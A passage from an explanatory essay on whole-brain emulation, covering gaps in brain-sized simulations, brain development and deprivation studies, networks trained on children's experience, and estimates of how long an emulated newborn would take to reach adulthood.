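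Suppose that *w* is 1. The activity is then twice the input when *g* is 0.5, ten times the input when *g* is 0.9, and a hundred times when *g* is 0.99. When *g* is 1 or more, the activity never settles. The wiring is the same in every case, yet a 10 per cent error in *g*, a property of the cells, can change the activity tenfold. Real networks are less fragile because they have inhibition and other ways of keeping themselves stable. But most of the cortex consists of neurons that excite one another in loops, and a connectome alone may not be enough to predict the activity in such loops.

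Recording from the living brain would help, though passive recording may not be enough. If we measure an activity of 10 without knowing the input, the input could be 5 with *g* at 0.5, or 1 with *g* at 0.9. To tell these apart, an experimenter can add one unit of input, for instance by stimulating the cells with light. Activity then rises by 2 in the first case and by 10 in the second. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment because recordings of undisturbed activity often fit more than one set of values.

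However, doing this across a human brain would be very hard. No existing method can record every spike from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings in mice cover about a million cortical neurons, out of 70 million in the whole brain, and they rely on a calcium signal that is slower than the spikes. The Allen Institute expects researchers would have to infer what some human neurons do from their connections and molecules. That might work if cells with the same molecules behave alike, but Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

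Neuromodulators are even harder to measure than spikes, and the brain-sized models described here don't include them. In the calculation above, a neuromodulator would change *g* for a whole group of cells at once. A model with one fixed *g* might resemble a brain in a single mood or state of alertness, but it could not wake up, become interested in something or fall asleep as a person does.

Of the missing components, glia, the brain's other main class of cell, are the one whose necessity is least certain. They clear used neurotransmitter from synapses and insulate nerve fibres, which changes how quickly spikes arrive. A model might represent these effects with a few extra numbers instead of simulating glial cells, but that would not be enough if glia also help store memories.

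The last gap is learning. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out of CerebroSim because they think biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain. Software is also an obstacle, because a program that models the growth of new connections has to create and delete synapses while it runs. Golosio and colleagues report that this now works on one GPU. They have yet to extend it to networks spread over many GPUs or to add efficient loading of a complete connectome from a file.

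### Where memories are stored

An emulation can start as an adult only if the original person's memories can be found in a scan of dead tissue. Some people have recovered from near-drowning after their brain activity had stopped, which provides some support for this possibility because it suggests that long-term memories don't depend on neurons firing continuously.

These recoveries do little to narrow down where memories are stored. The connections between neurons survive a period of electrical silence, but so do the sizes of synapses, the receptors in them, and the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. A memory could be stored in any or several of these, so the recoveries are no evidence that a map of the connections alone would capture a person's memories.

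A model that kept a trained fly's memory of a smell would be more direct evidence, although human memory could use further mechanisms.

Brain-sized simulations can't contribute to this question, because they contain no memories to look for.

### Why this is no evidence against emulation

Critics of emulation sometimes argue that size is not enough. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, they can't make simulations of the brain. This is true of current models, but it doesn't show that a faithful emulation would fail too.

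An emulation that started as an adult would inherit what someone else had learned, while one that started as a newborn would have to learn for itself. Large language models also learn, beginning with random connection strengths and acquiring their abilities through training. The Digital Brain and CerebroSim have no inherited learning and no means to learn.

The simulations also have no body and nothing to learn about. Their neurons' outside input is random noise, apart from the signals that Lu and colleagues derived from scans. The runs are also short, and even a healthy adult lying still in the dark for five minutes would show an observer little sign of intelligence.

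So these simulations would show no human cognition whether or not emulation works. Their failure shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether a faithful emulation would be as intelligent as its original, because people on both sides expect it. It counts only against the view that enough neurons with roughly human anatomy would begin to think by themselves, and even that view hasn't been properly tested. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, says that large networks can do things that small ones can't. He may be right, but a network could do new things and still be far from reasoning.

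If simulations fail because they lack certain details, adding those details should make a difference. Without this test, supporters could blame every failure on a missing detail, and no failure would count against emulation. In the fly, adding one electrical synapse let the escape signal reach the motor neuron for the jump. If teams kept adding well-measured details to a model, and it stopped getting closer to the animal while still behaving quite differently, that would be evidence against emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this work first in small animals, where researchers can collect the wiring, the molecules and the activity from the same individual.

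The large runs have still taught engineers that memory and the links between processors now limit brain models more than calculating speed does. In CerebroSim, the average message between processors is only 357 bytes, while the links work best with several thousand, so Feng and colleagues bundle messages together. A faithful emulation would have the same problem, but it couldn't use their method of regenerating synapses at random, and more complex neurons would slow it down further.

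### Stanford's planned digital twin

Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute has announced a very different project. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the results, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors, including the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

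The project will use a powerful fMRI scanner together with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. fMRI locates activity fairly precisely but responds slowly, while magnetoencephalography responds quickly but locates activity less precisely. Neither can pick out single neurons in a living person.

Stanford researchers and their collaborators have already trained an AI model of the mouse visual cortex on large sets of recordings (Bai 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*). The model predicts how neurons will respond to images, which could let scientists try an experiment on it before doing it on an animal.

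Stanford's human twin would be a simulation rather than an emulation. It would learn from brain scans whatever rule predicts them best, and that rule need not resemble the brain's own. The Digital Brain, by contrast, is built from simulated neurons and synapses, most of them wrong in detail, and is meant to reproduce the scans. The Stanford model may well predict scans better and be more useful for medicine, but it would still provide little evidence about whether a copy of a brain would have the original's intelligence.

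The model would also have little data on each person. The plan comes to about 140 hours of scanning per person, or roughly nine days of waking life. The model's answers about anything that never came up in the scanner would be guesses, much like those of a language model trained on a diary when the diary doesn't cover the topic.

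## What childhood contributes: evidence from children and from machines

An emulation of a newborn's brain would have to go through whatever turns a baby into an adult. Some of this is maturation, in which the brain changes on a biological schedule, and some is learning from experience. Engineers would have to build the rules of maturation into the model and supply the experience.

### How long the brain takes to mature

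A young brain makes many more synapses than it will keep. Huttenlocher and Dabholkar (1997), in *Regional differences in synaptogenesis in human cerebral cortex*, counted synapses in tissue from people who had died at different ages. In the part of the cortex that handles hearing, synapses were densest at about 3 months, and pruning, the removal of surplus synapses, had ended by age 12. In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, density peaked some time after 15 months and pruning continued into mid-adolescence. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form, and found that pruning lasted even longer. Children had two to three times as many spines as adults, and the number kept falling through the twenties.

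Glia also spend decades insulating nerve fibres with a fatty substance called myelin. *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers* reports that an MRI measure related to myelin does not level off across the cortex until about age 37.

The wiring between brain regions changes throughout life. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) analysed diffusion scans of 3,802 people, from newborns to 90-year-olds. They treated each brain as a network of 90 regions and calculated measures such as global efficiency, which is high when a signal can get from any region to any other in a few steps. They combined eleven of these measures into a single curve from birth to old age and looked for the ages at which it changed direction. After repeating this with 968 different settings, they found four main turning points, at about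 9, 32, 66 and 83. They call the period from 9 to 32 "adolescence". Global efficiency falls during childhood, rises from about 9 to a peak at 29, and then declines.

People can be capable adults before 32. The scans measured wiring, not ability, and people in their early twenties already hold jobs and bring up children. Age also explains little of the variation in wiring between people. Between 9 and 32, the correlation between age and global efficiency is 0.34, so age accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation, and many people of 20 must have more efficient networks than many people of 30. Efficiency has already begun to fall by 32, so that turning point marks the start of a decline as much as the end of growth. The brain keeps changing throughout life, so adulthood can't depend on those changes ending.

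Tests of ability give earlier dates. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Scores on tasks such as remembering strings of digits reached adult levels at about 16. Self-restraint and resistance to pressure from friends kept improving after 18. Adult capability includes judgement as well as memory, so the late teens or early twenties seem a reasonable date for it. Becoming a surgeon takes longer because of the medical training required, not because myelin is still developing.

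### Critical periods

Maturation and learning are hard to separate, because the brain's developmental schedule controls when some kinds of learning can happen. During a critical period, a particular experience has an unusually large and lasting effect. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that if they kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first few months, most cells in its visual cortex stopped responding to that eye, even after it was reopened. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had almost no effect.

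Takao Hensch and his colleagues later found part of the mechanism in mice. The critical period for vision begins when inhibitory neurons have matured enough. Mice that make too little of the inhibitory transmitter GABA don't enter it until they receive a drug that strengthens GABA's effect. The same drug can start the period early in normal mice. Experience also affects when the period ends, since animals that grow up in darkness stay in it longer.

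An emulated infant would therefore need a model of how its inhibitory cells mature, as well as the right learning rules at each synapse. If builders sped up only this maturation to save time, a critical period could close before the infant had seen or heard enough.

### Children who missed an early experience

The best evidence of what an emulated child would need comes from children who went without language or sight through misfortune, since depriving a child of either as an experiment would be unethical.

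The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied children from Romanian institutions. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, it is the only randomised trial to compare foster care with institutional care. Researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 30 months and randomly assigned half of them to foster families. The other half received care as usual, which at first meant staying where they were. Without random assignment, families might have chosen the healthiest children. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the two groups started out alike in age, development, height, weight and head size.

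*Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) reports that at four and a half, the children who had received care as usual had an average IQ of 73, and those in foster care had an average of 81. A comparison group who had always lived with their families in Bucharest averaged 109. Foster care therefore raised average IQ by about 8 points, or half a standard deviation, but left the children 28 points below the comparison group. Earlier placement was associated with higher scores. At three and a half, children who had joined a foster family before 18 months scored about 94 on a test of development, while those who had moved after 30 months scored about 80.

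The 8-point difference probably understates the harm of growing up in an institution. The researchers let children in the care-as-usual group move to families when places came up, so the two groups' lives became more alike over time. The 28-point gap is harder to interpret, because abandonment wasn't random, and the children in institutions may have differed from the comparison group before birth. Age at placement wasn't random either.

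*Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes typical institutions as having many children per caregiver, rigid schedules, and long periods when children are alone. These children had food and shelter and could hear adults talking, but few adults responded to them. An emulated infant given a large library of video and speech but nobody to respond to it might be in a similar position.

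Deaf children provide the evidence on language. According to *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language*, 90 to 95 per cent of them have hearing parents, and most of those aren't exposed to a sign language in early childhood. Some have almost no usable language until they go to a school where people sign. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* reports on a study of 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language daily for at least 30 years. All understood its basic word order nearly perfectly. But those who were first exposed to it after age 12 had trouble with morphology, the changes in a sign's form that alter its meaning. They left out required parts and were inconsistent across test items. Even people who had started at 4 to 6 scored lower on morphology than people whose deaf parents had signed to them from birth.

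The cause is probably the lack of any language early in life. It can't be a lack of practice, because thirty years is more than enough to learn a second language well. *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, 2002) compared people who had all learned to sign late. Those who had heard and spoken a language before they became deaf did much better than those who were born deaf and had had little language of any kind. Early experience of one language seems to prepare the brain to learn others, whether spoken or signed. Late learners may also have missed schooling and conversation, so it is difficult to say how much of the effect is due to a biological limit.

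For vision, the important experience comes even earlier. *Early visual experience and face processing* (Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues, 2001) describes tests of 14 people who were born with cataracts in both eyes and had surgery at 2 to 6 months old. More than nine years later, they could tell faces apart by the shape of the eyes and mouth but were poor at noticing differences in the spacing between features. Ordinary children take years to become good at this, so a few months without clear images damaged a skill that normally develops much later.

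People who gain their sight later can still learn a lot. Project Prakash finds children in India who were born blind from treatable causes, and *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* reports that it had operated on more than 400 by 2013. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011) tested five of the project's patients, aged 8 to 17, soon after surgery. They matched shapes with 92 per cent accuracy by sight and 98 per cent by touch. When they felt a shape and then had to pick it out by sight, they scored 58 per cent, where chance was 50. They couldn't link sight with touch when they first saw, but they learned to do so quickly once they could use both.

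An emulated infant would therefore need patterned light from the first months, responsive carers well before its second birthday, and a full language from the start, even if its brain were copied perfectly. Without these, it might still grow up able to work and hold a conversation, as late signers do, but with gaps that more practice wouldn't close. An emulation of an adult wouldn't need this early experience, because the adult would already have had it.

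### What a long childhood might be for

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that childhood is a protected period of wide exploration. Every learner has to choose between using what it already knows and trying something new. Trying new things wastes time and usually fails, but children can still do it because adults feed and protect them.

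Gopnik compares growing up to simulated annealing, a method by which computers search for good solutions. The program repeatedly makes a random change to its current solution. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change for the worse with a probability of

e^(−loss ÷ temperature)

If the loss is 1, the program accepts the worse solution 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2, but less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.2. The program starts at a high temperature and tries many unpromising ideas, then cools and improves the best one it has found. A program that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on the first fairly good solution.

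Liquin and Gopnik (2022) tested the idea in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, using a game in which players could gain or lose rewards by trying different objects. Adults tended to avoid anything that resembled an object that had lost them rewards, and so never discovered that their rule for which objects to avoid was wrong. Children aged about 4 to 7 tried more objects, although they too expected to lose rewards by doing so, and more of them worked out the real rule. When the researchers showed adults the kind of evidence that children had collected, the adults learned as well as the children. This suggests that children did better in this game because of what they tried, rather than because they had a better way of learning.

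Cutting out play to shorten an emulated childhood might therefore remove something important. But one game can't show that exploration has to last as long as it does in people.

Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) offer a related explanation of infancy in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*. They propose that babies spend their helpless months learning a general model of the world, much as engineers train a large AI model on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks. Such a model would be slow to build but would make later learning faster. Cusack and colleagues also compare the timing of brain development across species and conclude that human brains aren't unusually immature at birth, which challenges the common view that babies are helpless because they are born early.

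The proposal fits the evidence from cataract patients, whose early loss of vision affected a skill that develops years later. It would also explain why a baby who seems to be doing very little can't skip the first year. But it is still an analogy, and a baby's helplessness may also have other causes, such as weak muscles and slow nerve fibres.

### Turing's child machine

In his 1950 paper, Turing suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought might be easier than building an adult's mind directly. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He had already tried to teach a small child machine, but considered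 his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

His assumption about education is almost certainly right for a faithful emulation of a newborn, which would learn as the original would have and so need the same lessons. But it has been a poor guide to other learning machines. Engineers train large language models on trillions of words, and a person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. Yet the training takes months, because computers can process many texts at once.

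Turing's comparison of the child's brain to a notebook is easier to test. If the newborn brain contained very little mechanism, a general learning program should be able to learn what a young animal learns from the same experience.

### Networks trained on a chick's experience

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University tests this with newborn chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used data from 35 chicks that hatched in darkness. Each chick spent its first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, turning back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks could choose between this object and an unfamiliar one, and they recognised the familiar one from eleven new angles.

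The team then built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 10,000 images from an artificial agent moving around in it. They trained neural networks on these images without labels. Five kinds of network scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent at recognising the object from new angles, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Like the chicks, the networks could do this after training with a single object seen from a limited range of angles.

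The team trained a small extra program on labelled images of both objects to get an answer out of each network, whereas the chicks never received any labelled images. The networks also had useful structure before they learned anything. They were designed on the assumption that neighbouring parts of an image belong together, and an untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1 per cent with this design alone. A smaller network with 10 layers started at 60.1 per cent and reached 88.9 after training, so learning can make up for some missing structure.

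The chicks also needed the right kind of experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Other experiments from the laboratory show that chicks form distorted memories of objects that move too fast. A virtual nursery with flat or jerky graphics might cause an emulated infant similar problems.

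Some of the brain's structure may come from learning before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before an animal can see. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves to train networks with no built-in assumptions about space. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in a newborn's visual system. This gives anyone who wants to grow an emulation from an embryo a reason to include the waves, although it doesn't prove that brains get their structure in the same way. A scan of a newborn's brain would already contain the waves' effects.

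A baby's poor eyesight may be useful too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that started at the quality of an infant's vision and gradually improved in sharpness, contrast and colour. The networks learned to recognise objects more by shape than by texture, as people do, and the gradual change in contrast alone was enough to cause this. An emulated newborn with perfect cameras for eyes might therefore be worse at learning to see than one with a baby's eyesight.

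### Networks trained on a child's experience

Small head-mounted cameras let researchers record roughly what a child sees and hears. The BabyView collection has more than 860 hours of video from about thirty young children, or around three months of waking life in total. Two 2026 projects that used it got very different results.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network to take one whole frame of video and a tenth of another frame from less than half a second later, and predict the rest of the later frame. To do this well, the network has to learn what things look like and how they move. The team can then find an object in a picture by shifting one small patch and checking which other parts the network predicts will move with it.

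The network was more than 90 per cent accurate at judging which of two points was further away, and about as good at outlining objects as some programs trained on labelled pictures. It did nearly as well with only 132 hours of recordings from a single child, even when it was trained on them just once and in roughly the order they were made. Those conditions are close to a child's own, and the result is good evidence that a few months of ordinary visual experience contain enough information to learn a lot about objects and space. However, the network doesn't learn what anything is called and has no memory of objects that have gone out of view.

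Naming things proved much harder. Lin, Rust and colleagues (*EgoBabyVLM*, 2026) trained two kinds of network on the same children's video together with the speech around them. On tests of matching words and sentences to pictures, the networks scored 53.6 and 50.5 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 per cent after training on a similar amount of carefully captioned photographs.

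Lin and colleagues trace the difference to how rarely the speech around a child describes what is in view. A parent may say "we'll see Grandma later" while putting on the child's shoes. As the team assigned more of the photographs' captions to the wrong pictures, the better network's score fell steadily to chance. Children manage with poorly matched speech, perhaps because they follow a speaker's gaze, remember what happened a minute ago, and can point at things and get an answer. The networks could do none of this. They also had less experience than a one-year-old, so the experiment doesn't show that training on a few thousand hours would have failed too.

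### Learning grammar from a child's share of words

A child of five has heard about 50 million words, or 27,000 a day, and already has grammar close to an adult's, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, tests how well a language model can perform when trained on a similar amount. Its main tracks allow up to 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a further track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

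A common test uses pairs of sentences that are identical except for a grammatical mistake in one of them. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' comparison scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, while individual adults score close to 90. The models do much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. Some hardly beat chance at telling correctly formed questions from incorrect ones, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help.

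The competition's organisers, Wilcox et al. (2025), are more positive. They conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, although not yet by mechanisms that are plausible in people. The two assessments are compatible, since a model can learn most of English grammar from this much text and still miss parts that five-year-olds know.

The training also differs from childhood in ways that favour the models. The rules now allow ten passes through the data, so a model given 100 million words can train on a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. Much of the text was never speech. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better or worse on the grammar test than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that the models learn differently from children,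 which seems right, since a toddler would learn very little from hearing an encyclopedia read aloud.

### Why these networks are an imperfect guide

None of these networks is a copy of a brain. Their units are simpler than real neurons, and they learn by rules that engineers chose. Most of these rules adjust every connection according to an error calculated for the whole network, which biologists doubt that brains can do. The networks trained on children's video and speech only watch and listen, whereas a child also acts and sees what happens.

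A network's failure is therefore weak evidence that an emulation started from a newborn's brain would fail too. Babies learn to talk from the experience they get, so we know some mechanism can do it, and a faithful copy of a newborn's brain would contain that mechanism even if no one understood it. If the copy learned badly, the BabyLM results wouldn't help its builders much in finding the fault.

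A network's success is more informative, but it is evidence about the experience rather than the brain. When a network learns to judge depth from 132 hours of one child's video, this shows that the video contained enough information to learn that skill. Builders could use such tests to check a virtual nursery before putting an emulated infant in it. If no network could learn about solid objects from the nursery's images, that would be a reason to improve the images first. The tests would be less useful for conversation and care, which depend on how other people respond to what the child does.

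## How long an emulated brain would take to reach adult capability

The time needed depends mainly on whether the emulation starts as an adult or a newborn. An adult copy would only have to get used to its new body and senses, while a newborn would have to grow up. A faster computer would shorten either process, though living people may be unable to keep up with a child emulated at very high speed.

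### Starting as an adult

Nobody knows how long an emulated adult would need to adjust to a robotic or virtual body. The nearest comparisons are with people who receive artificial senses or limbs. A cochlear implant replaces the ear's thousands of sound-sensing cells with one or two dozen electrodes. Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak often find the sound harsh and hard to follow at first, and most of their improvement in understanding speech comes within the first year. People who lose a leg usually need months of practice to walk well on an artificial one, and most still feel the missing leg.

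This suggests an adjustment of a few months to a year or two, but the comparison is rough. Someone with an implant keeps the rest of their body, whereas an emulation would have to get used to new eyes, ears, skin and limbs all at once, which it could not do without plasticity. But engineers could make this easier by measuring the person's body before the scan, building the virtual one to match, and sending the emulated auditory nerve much more detailed signals than an implant can.

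In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) suggested that an emulation with simple fingers and eyes or ears could write novels or do mathematics, and that better bodies would eventually let it do most jobs. He expected an emulation with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide. He gave no evidence for these predictions, although people with severe paralysis have written books.

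An adult emulation might also have to learn a new job. Hanson points out that a fast emulation could read the textbooks quickly, but that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. The first emulations would have human colleagues, who work at ordinary speed.

### Starting as a newborn

If growing up takes *Y* subjective years and the emulation runs at speed factor *s*, the wait in wall-clock time is

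*T* = *Y* ÷ *s*

People reach adult performance on tests of memory and self-restraint in their late teens or early twenties, so 18 is a fairly low value for *Y*, while 30 allows for long professional training. The table also includes an emulation that starts as an adult, with a guess of one subjective year for it to adjust. The Fudan University team measured the speed of 1/65 for the Digital Brain at its most realistic firing rate.

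| Speed factor | Adult start, 1 year of adjustment | Newborn start, *Y* = 18 | Newborn start, *Y* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 1,800 years | 3,000 years |
| 1/65 (measured) | 65 years | 1,170 years | 1,950 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 18 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 1.8 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 6.6 days | 11 days |

At the measured speed, even an adult emulation would need a human lifetime to get used to its body. The time in the measured row is also too short, because a model that could grow up would need more computation per simulated second than the Digital Brain did.

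The bottom rows are arithmetic rather than forecasts, because no measured run of a brain-sized network has reached even natural speed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed, but he is describing an economy that already builds specialised hardware for them.

The top rows are misleading in a different way, because nobody would leave an emulation on the same computer for 1,170 years. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, notes that the record for passing signals around a large network rose from 24 trillion to 100 trillion links per second between 2014 and 2021. That is a doubling about every 3.4 years. Suppose that an emulated newborn starts at 1/65 of natural speed and its builders keep moving it to faster machines at that rate. After *t* years of wall-clock time its subjective age is

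age = (1/65) × (3.4 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t*/3.4) − 1)

The emulation would reach natural speed after about 20 years, when it was nearly five, and turn 18 about seven years later. This trend is uncertain because it depends on one record-breaking machine, and the second-fastest computer in 2021 was no faster than the 2014 record. But if computers keep improving at roughly this pace, 27 years is a more realistic estimate than 1,170.

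### Starting before birth, or partway through childhood

An emulation that started as an embryo would have to go through gestation before childhood. If the model of growth ran at the same speed as the later brain, nine months of gestation would take 75 years at a speed factor of 0.01, four weeks at 10, and about six and a half hours at 1,000.

But the model of growth would probably run more slowly, because it has to represent the genes and chemistry that make cells divide, move and specialise. Gene expression first appears at the proteome level of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, which needs 100 million times as much computing power as a spiking network. On those figures, a computer that could run a spiking brain at 1,000 times natural speed would need 75,000 years to simulate the nine months of pregnancy. This is an overestimate, since the figures are for a whole adult brain and an embryo starts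 with very few cells. Still, unless builders found much simpler rules for growth, simulating the pregnancy could take longer than simulating the childhood.

Peter McCluskey, a blogger who has written about Hanson's work, is more hopeful. In *Will young ems be created?* ("em" is Hanson's word for an emulation), he guesses that modelling the extra types of cell would make the task two to five times as hard as emulating an adult brain. He is less sure about errors in modelling cell division, which can build up. A single cell has to double about 36 times to produce 86 billion neurons, so a model that made just 1 per cent too many cells at each doubling would produce 43 per cent too many neurons. Real embryos correct such errors, partly by killing surplus cells, and the model would have to include those corrections.

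McCluskey thinks researchers would need to observe real fetuses in subcellular detail, though chimpanzee embryos might provide much of the data. One advantage he notes is that researchers could easily create many emulated embryos and test different models of growth until one worked. They could compare each emulated embryo with real fetuses long before birth, so they might detect a bad model of early growth within a few simulated weeks.

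Builders could also scan a child. If the child is *a* years old at the time, the remaining wait is

*T* = (*Y* − *a*) ÷ *s*

If *Y* is 18, an emulation of a ten-year-old would need eight subjective years, and an emulation of a sixteen-year-old would need two. The ten-year-old's emulation would also be past the early critical periods, which would be the hardest to reproduce. But because the scan destroys the brain, scanning a child would mean killing a living child or scanning one who had just died. McCluskey doubts that any country would at first allow scans of people much younger than 16.

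### The limit set by living people

An emulated child running at 1,000 times natural speed could not hold a conversation with a living adult. If the adult took two seconds to say "good morning", the child would experience it as more than half an hour. To talk to people, the emulation would have to slow down to about natural speed.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the upbringing needs living people and the rest can happen at full speed. The two parts take *fY* and (1 − *f*)*Y* ÷ *s*, so

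*T* = *Y* × [(1 − *f*) ÷ *s* + *f*]

With *Y* = 18, *f* = 0.05 and *s* = 1,000, *T* is about 11 months instead of 6.6 days. Nearly all of the 11 months is time spent with people, so an infinitely fast computer would shorten *T* by only another six days, to its minimum of *fY*. The value of *f* is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much human contact a child could do without.

Five per cent of childhood is 72 minutes a day, much less attention than most babies get. If the child needed people for eight hours a day, *f* would be a third and growing up would take six years.

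After each 72-minute visit, the rest of the child's day and night would pass in 82 seconds and the next visit would begin, so several carers would have to work in shifts around the clock. If the builders wanted one person to make all the visits, working 40 hours a week, they would have to pause the child whenever that person went home, and the childhood would take nearly four years.

Physical objects set a similar limit. A spoon that falls one metre from a high chair lands in less than half a second, but an emulated child running at 1,000 times natural speed would watch it fall for seven and a half minutes. A fast child would therefore need a virtual body in a virtual world that runs as fast as its brain.

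Byrnes writes in his post that fast computers wouldn't help much if an artificial mind could learn only by controlling a real robot and talking to people for tens of thousands of hours. Thirty thousand hours is about 3.4 years without a break. He thinks this much real-world training is highly unlikely to be necessary, because programmers could use videos, books and virtual reality, and add a little real-world practice at the end. He may be right about the AI he has in mind, which would learn the way a brain does without being a copy of anyone's brain. But the evidence from Romanian institutions suggests that an emulated newborn would need someone to respond to it.

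Adult emulations could replace living carers. Running at 1,000 times natural speed, they could keep up with the child, which would bring *f* close to zero and the wait back to about a week. A language model could also respond quickly enough, but nobody knows whether a child could grow up normally with one as its main company. The fastest childhoods would therefore probably have to wait until builders had successfully emulated adults.

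### Childhoods that go wrong

All these figures assume that the first attempt works. Some faults in a model of development would make the network fall silent or have a seizure within seconds, but others might take years to appear. If the model pruned too many synapses in the prefrontal cortex, for example, the emulated child might seem normal until its teens and then never develop an adult's judgement.

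If *n* attempts fail, each at subjective age *a*, and the next succeeds, the total wait is

*T* = (*n* × *a* + *Y*) ÷ *s*

If three emulations failed at age 12 and a fourth succeeded at 18, running them one after another would take 54 years at natural speed, longer than most scientific careers. At 1,000 times natural speed it would take 20 days, or about two years and nine months if living people had to provide 5 per cent of each upbringing. Builders could save time by running several versions side by side, but they would need more computers and couldn't use what they learned from one failure to design the others.

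Byrnes thinks that one or two full-length runs might be enough. His example is the language model GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained at full size only once, after choosing its settings from smaller experiments. The example is less useful for emulations, because there's no small version of a human childhood to test first. An emulated mouse, which would grow up in about two months of subjective time, could show whether the model's inhibitory cells matured and its critical periods opened and closed on schedule, but it couldn't reveal a fault in how the human model learns grammar.

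Byrnes also expects that people could often repair a partly trained system instead of starting again. This should suit emulations well, because their builders could save a copy every month. If a fault arose at age two but was only noticed at eight, they could return to the two-year-old copy, correct the model and lose only six subjective years, though it would be hard to work out when the fault began. They could also raise the same saved infant twice, once with a different model and once with different care, to find out which had caused the problem, which no study of real children can do.

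### The "lifetime anchor"

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies when powerful AI might arrive, used the length of a human childhood in a 2020 draft report to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system. Her "lifetime anchor" is the number of operations needed to run a brain from birth to adulthood:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

A billion seconds is about 32 years, which Cotra rounds to 30 subjective years. According to Byrnes, Cotra put the cost of 10²⁴ operations at about 10 million dollars in 2019.

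The figure of 10¹⁵ comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, by any method. An emulation that copies every neuron could need far more computing. Over a billion seconds, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates come to 10²⁷ operations for a spiking network and 10³¹ for a model with ion channels and neuromodulators. At Cotra's 2019 price, the childhood would cost 10 billion dollars for the spiking network and 100 trillion for the more detailed model. Computing has become cheaper since then, but the ratios between the costs are the same.

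Byrnes explains why copying the brain's parts takes much more computation than copying its method. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Similarly, some circuits of about 30 neurons do little more than produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace such a circuit with a single line of code for a sine wave.

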